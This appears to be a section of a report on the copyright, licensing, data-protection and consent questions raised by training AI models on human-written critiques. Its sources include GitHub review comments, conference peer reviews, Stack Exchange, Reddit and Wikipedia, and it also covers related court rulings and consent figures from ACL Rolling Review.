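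Copyright protects wording, not ideas. Nobody owns a reviewer's point that a row might not be a list, but training on the reviewer's sentence involves copying it. This is true whether the model being trained is a critic or the one that does the work. Google and Meta largely avoid the problem when they use their own programmers' comments, because employers normally own what employees write for their jobs.

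### What GitHub's terms allow

Under GitHub's current terms, which took effect on 27 April 2026, users own what they post, including comments, but give GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, the right to train AI models on it. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service*, a page that tracks the terms, still listed AI training rights in the version of 16 September.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains how individual users can opt out of training, but the opt-out covers only their inputs to GitHub's AI features and the outputs they receive. A reviewer who opts out still licenses public comments to GitHub and Microsoft for training. GitHub doesn't train on stored private code, but it may train on private code that individual users give to Copilot if they haven't opted out.

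Other developers have a weaker position. Under one clause of GitHub's terms, anyone who adds content to a licensed repository licenses that content on the same terms. GitHub defines content to include text, so the MIT licence might cover a comment on an MIT project. But GitHub explains the clause as the open-source custom of licensing contributions on the same terms as the project, which suggests code and documentation. A review comment isn't one of the project's files, and copying the repository doesn't copy the comment. Developers who rely on this clause to republish comments are taking a risk.

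The terms also do not restrict "lawful access" to public repositories. This helps a developer who wants to download comments, but it does not settle whether copying them for training is lawful.

A further condition applies to companies with at least 700 million monthly users. If such a company automatically collects public GitHub content to train a commercial model, it gives up any terms that would stop GitHub from collecting public content on the company's sites. Academic research is exempt.

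GitHub's licence to a comment ends when its author removes it, but the terms include no promise to retrain a model that has already learned from it. Closing an account isn't enough to remove a comment, because GitHub keeps what people have contributed to other users' repositories.

### Peer reviews with and without a licence

Researchers generally treat reviews on OpenReview as free to reuse under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows copying, changes and commercial use if the source is credited. Ma and colleagues rely on this licence for the reviews and authors' replies in their training data, but note that the papers themselves have various licences. A dataset may therefore be allowed to republish a review but not the paper passages that the review criticises. *ReviewScore* (2025) uses the same licence, citing OpenReview's terms. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal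 Process* (2025) applies it to records of score changes that are no longer normally available.

The terms for reusing peer reviews used to be much less clear. *Yes-Yes-Yes* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) found that neither ICLR nor NeurIPS had published information about reviewers' consent or the conditions for reuse, and that no existing dataset of peer reviews had a clear licence. A site can pass on only the rights its users have given it, so a licence notice today doesn't show what a reviewer agreed to in 2018.

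In *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR* (2023), the same researchers argued that reusing those earlier reviews for research was illegal because there was no consent or licence. That is probably too sweeping, since some countries have copyright exceptions for research, and data protection law allows personal data to be used on grounds other than consent.

Dycke and colleagues' alternative was to ask everyone involved for consent. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) handles peer review for major conferences on language processing. Under its original scheme, a review became public only if the reviewer donated it, a conference accepted the paper and the authors agreed. Dycke and colleagues counted how many reviews from September to November 2021 remained after each step.

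| Stage | Reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 11,621 | 3,591 |
| The reviewer agreed | 5,656 | 2,884 |
| The conference accepted the paper | 1,815 | 923 |
| The authors agreed | 463 | 235 |

Only 4 percent of the reviews became public. Reviewers' decisions to donate hardly changed the distribution of scores, but limiting the data to accepted papers made the scores more positive. The public reviews would therefore include few examples of papers with a fatal flaw for training a critic. The licence also prohibits commercial use, so it doesn't let a company train a commercial reviewing tool on the reviews.

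ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) sets new terms from the May 2026 cycle. Donated data about papers that aren't accepted stays confidential for two years after submission and may then become public. The collection can also include reviews and scores from before and after the authors' reply, which would help developers match each review to its stage of the discussion.

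Donors can't legally withdraw a review once they have licensed it. Dycke and colleagues chose a licence over simple consent partly because people can withdraw consent, and experiments are hard to repeat on a dataset that keeps changing. They promise reasonable efforts to remove a review in exceptional cases, but they can't remove it from copies other people have made.

Journals' terms vary more. *Nature* publishes reviewers' reports with all research papers submitted since June 2025. *MMReview* (2025) describes reviews from *Nature*, NeurIPS and OpenReview as available under CC BY 4.0. A developer should still check each report's licence, because many *Nature* articles aren't open access. Cureus (2025), a medical journal, changed its terms to ban AI training on its content and accused AI companies of reading Creative Commons licences too broadly.

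### Stack Exchange's licence and its data dumps

Comments on Stack Exchange come with an explicit licence, unlike most comments on GitHub. All public contributions are under CC BY-SA, which requires credit and "share-alike", meaning that anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same or a compatible licence. According to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*, version 2.5 applies to posts before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 to posts from then until 1 May 2018, and version 4.0 to later ones.

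Stack Exchange used to upload copies of all this text, known as data dumps, to the Internet Archive. *The data dump diversion* (2023) quotes a former employee who said that the company disabled the upload in March 2023 and required senior leaders' approval to restart it. The dumps later resumed, but in July 2024 the company announced that people would have to log in to its own site to get them. According to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, they would also have to agree to use the files only for "projects that do not include training a large language model".

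Users objected that Stack Exchange's download terms add restrictions that CC BY-SA forbids. The licence does bar anyone who shares the material from imposing terms that limit what recipients may do with it. However, the only penalty for passing the files on for AI training is that the company may refuse future downloads, which the licence does not require it to provide. Copies already downloaded stay under CC BY-SA, and this has allowed volunteers to publish an unofficial replacement, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025).

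Stack Overflow was open about having a commercial motive. *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024) quotes its aim of putting "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers". The company sells access to its public dataset for training and names Google Cloud and OpenAI as partners. *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes this access as a subscription and says that partners who lose it must retrain their models without the data. Stack Exchange has also blocked web crawlers that aren't on an approved list, after automated collection grew by a million requests a day over a year.

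The company can probably sell more than convenient access to posts. Its terms put them under CC BY-SA but give it a separate right to "commercially exploit" them. Some users read this as a second licence, which would let the company sell the text without the Creative Commons conditions. Others think those conditions still apply, or that the older terms gave the company less freedom with posts from before 2018.

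### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit members own their posts but grant the company a licence that it can pass on to others, including for AI training. In 2023 Reddit announced that AI developers would have to pay for its data, as *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data* reported. It made agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and Google's was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Reddit posts have no general Creative Commons licence that a developer without an agreement could rely on.

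Wikipedia has some of the clearest permissions of the large public sources. Contributors keep their copyright and license their text under CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone can download the text and the history of each page, including for commercial use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, also charges large companies for faster and more reliable access, but this doesn't give them an exclusive right to the text.

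### Fair use in American courts

In the United States, a developer who copies work without permission can argue fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. Trial courts applied this test to AI training in three 2025 rulings.

| Case | Training text | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February | Editors' summaries of points of law | Not fair use |
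| Bartz v. Anthropic, June | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June | Books | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |

Of these cases, Thomson Reuters v. Ross involves the material closest to critiques, because editors wrote the summaries as short notes for professional readers. Ross used the summaries to build a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own, and this counted heavily against Ross. The tool wasn't generative AI, so the judge didn't decide how the fair use test applies to a model that writes new text. Ross appealed the ruling.

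The judges disagreed about whether lost sales of training data count as harm. The judge in the Ross case counted this potential market, but those in the two book cases did not. If such losses count, the agreements that Stack Overflow and Reddit have signed are evidence that unlicensed training does damage. Even then, the buyers pay the platform and not the people who wrote the comments, so an individual writer may struggle to show a loss.

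How a developer obtained the text can also matter. Anthropic settled the rest of its case for $1.5 billion after the ruling on pirated copies. A developer who trains on leaked confidential reviews would have a much weaker defence than one who downloads public ones.

Platforms usually can't sue for infringement of copyrights that belong to their users, so they sue on other grounds. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic for breaking its user agreement, among other claims. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit also complained that Anthropic, unlike Reddit's paying partners, had no arrangement for removing posts that users later deleted. Anthropic disputed the claims.

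That October, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-collection companies, alleging that they had obtained its posts through Google's search results. Reddit said it had made a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service reproduced it within hours. Perplexity denied wrongdoing and said it didn't train AI models on the content.

Contract claims over copying can fail if they conflict with copyright law. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data collector Bright Data, holding that X couldn't use its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own when copyright law might allow that copying. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

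### Would a trained model need credits and a licence?

Someone who publishes a dataset of Stack Exchange comments has to credit the writers, mark any changes and keep the share-alike licence. A list of links to the original posts can supply the credit. A peer reviewer's anonymity need not prevent reuse under CC BY 4.0, because the licence requires users to keep only the identification that came with the text.

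It is much less clear what these conditions require of a trained model. They apply only to uses that need permission under copyright law, so if training is fair use, the developer doesn't have to comply with them. If training does need permission, the next question is whether the model is an adapted version of the comments. Those who think it is argue that developers built the model from the comments and that it can sometimes reproduce them. If they are right, anyone who shares a model trained on Stack Exchange might have to release it under CC BY-SA and credit a very large number of people.

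The opposing view is that a model is a set of numbers describing patterns in language, and that nobody can read a particular comment in it. In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple requests could get the models to reproduce them. A London court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of its training photographs because it didn't store them.

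A strict reading, under which a model is an adapted version of its training data, would also make some sources impossible to combine. ARR's licence forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to do the same, while Stack Exchange's requires adapted versions to allow it. No licence for a model trained on both could satisfy both conditions. This is a practical argument against the strict reading, though a court could just as well conclude that developers shouldn't combine the two sources.

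Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over attribution in 2022, claiming that Copilot reproduced open-source code without its licence notices. In 2024 the judge dismissed a claim about removing copyright information because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code, but let a claim about breach of the open-source licences continue. The programmers appealed the dismissal. A claim about removing copyright information would be even harder to win against a critic model that restates the substance of reviewers' comments in new words.

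### European rules on mining and personal data

EU copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. Under a 2019 directive, universities and other research organisations can copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Anyone else can also copy works for mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

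The rule fits critiques poorly. People who comment on GitHub or Stack Exchange own the copyright in their comments, but the sites control the files that tell crawlers what they may collect. It is unclear whether a site's restrictions count as a reservation of rights by the writers, especially when the writers have licensed their text for anyone to reuse.

Data protection law applies separately from licensing, so a licence from the critic doesn't remove the rights of the person criticised. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are personal data about the candidate and also relate to the examiner. If a code or paper review names the person whose work is reviewed, that person and the reviewer could similarly both have rights over the same comment.

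Removing names may be enough in some cases. In September 2025 the same court ruled on comments that an EU agency had given to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. It held that an opinion is personal data about the person who expressed it, but that coded data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify that person. Removing names is less likely to be enough for searchable public comments than for confidential ones, because a recipient can search for the text to find who wrote it.

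Companies don't always need consent to use personal data. GitHub gives "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for AI development in the European Economic Area and the UK. It has to weigh that interest against users' rights, and users can object or ask it to delete their data. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, but only after a case-by-case assessment. That assessment includes what people could reasonably expect, and someone who posted a code review in 2015 could hardly have expected it to be used to train a coding agent.

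Regulators can act quickly against a company they think is breaking the law. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow* reports that Brazil's regulator banned Meta in July 2024 from training on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of about $8,800 for each day it failed to comply. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to changes. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop similar training by Meta.

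### When a model rewrites the critique

Rewriting a critique doesn't remove the reviewer's rights, at least when much of the original wording survives. CC BY and CC BY-SA both allow changes, but a developer who shares the result has to say that it has been changed. That notice also makes it clearer that a reason invented by a model may not be the reviewer's.

The company that supplies the rewriting model also sets conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. According to *A Note on Code Quality Score*, a "restricted use license" kept Meta's team from using closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as judges to produce training feedback for its code review system. The team still used three closed models to help create the system's test set.

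It is less clear how such terms affect a specialised model. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite peer reviews, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. A small model that only reviews papers hardly competes with ChatGPT in general, but it could count as a competitor for reviewing papers, which ChatGPT can also do.

Open models also have licence conditions. The Llama 3.1 licence lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model must begin its name with "Llama". This naming rule would apply to any released version of the DeepSeek model that Ben Sghaier's team trained on comments rewritten by Llama. Recording which model rewrote each critique is therefore useful for legal as well as scientific reasons.

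These restrictions are contractual, so they generally bind the model supplier's customer but not other people who find the output. If a programmer posts an AI-written review on GitHub, another developer who collects it may have agreed to GitHub's terms but not to the model supplier's. As a result, a developer can face stricter limits on critiques it generates with the model than on the same text collected from the web.

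Human-written data can have similar limits. Wang and colleagues released the data for Shepherd, including critiques they had paid for, under a licence that prohibits commercial use. Volunteers on Stack Exchange had allowed commercial use of their critiques.

### What reviewers agreed to

Even when using critiques is legal, it may not be fair. One argument that it is fair is that many critics chose to write in public. Reviewers at ICLR know that anyone can read their reviews, and people who answer questions on Stack Overflow usually want to help strangers. A person may learn to program from those answers and then sell software without asking or paying the writers. Dycke and colleagues also hope that collected reviews will lead to better tools for training inexperienced reviewers, which would benefit the community that wrote the reviews.

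Some object that willingness to help a reader isn't consent to train a commercial product, especially one that might replace the writer. Many reviewers didn't write for the public. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers that everything they receive about submissions and reviews is confidential, and that they shouldn't give it to services that may keep it. A reviewer who expected only an editor and the authors to read a report may have been blunter than they would have been in public. Employees at Google or Meta may have known that their employer owned their comments, but few could have refused to write any.

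According to ABC News, Stack Overflow's chief executive said that only users in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million, had deleted posts to protest against the OpenAI agreement. The company suspended their accounts. The number of protesters is a poor measure of opposition, since most people who dislike a policy don't delete years of work, and others may have stopped contributing without saying why.

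The ARR figures are better because the organisers asked people directly. Of 4,138 active reviewers, counted separately each month, 2,147 answered, and only 6 percent of those refused. The people whose work the reviews criticised were much less willing. For accepted papers whose authors responded, the authors refused to donate anything in 56 percent of cases. Some may have wanted to keep an early draft private, but others told the organisers they were worried about unfair negative reviews becoming public.

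The share of reviewers counted as consenting also depends on the default. About 2,011 reviewers said yes, 136 said no and 1,991 didn't answer. ARR counted silence as refusal, so it had permission from 49 percent. Under an opt-out rule like the one GitHub uses for Copilot, silence would have counted as permission, bringing the share to 97 percent. Even the reviewers who said yes agreed only to a public research dataset for non-commercial use. Nobody asked the reviewers whether a company could train a product on their work.
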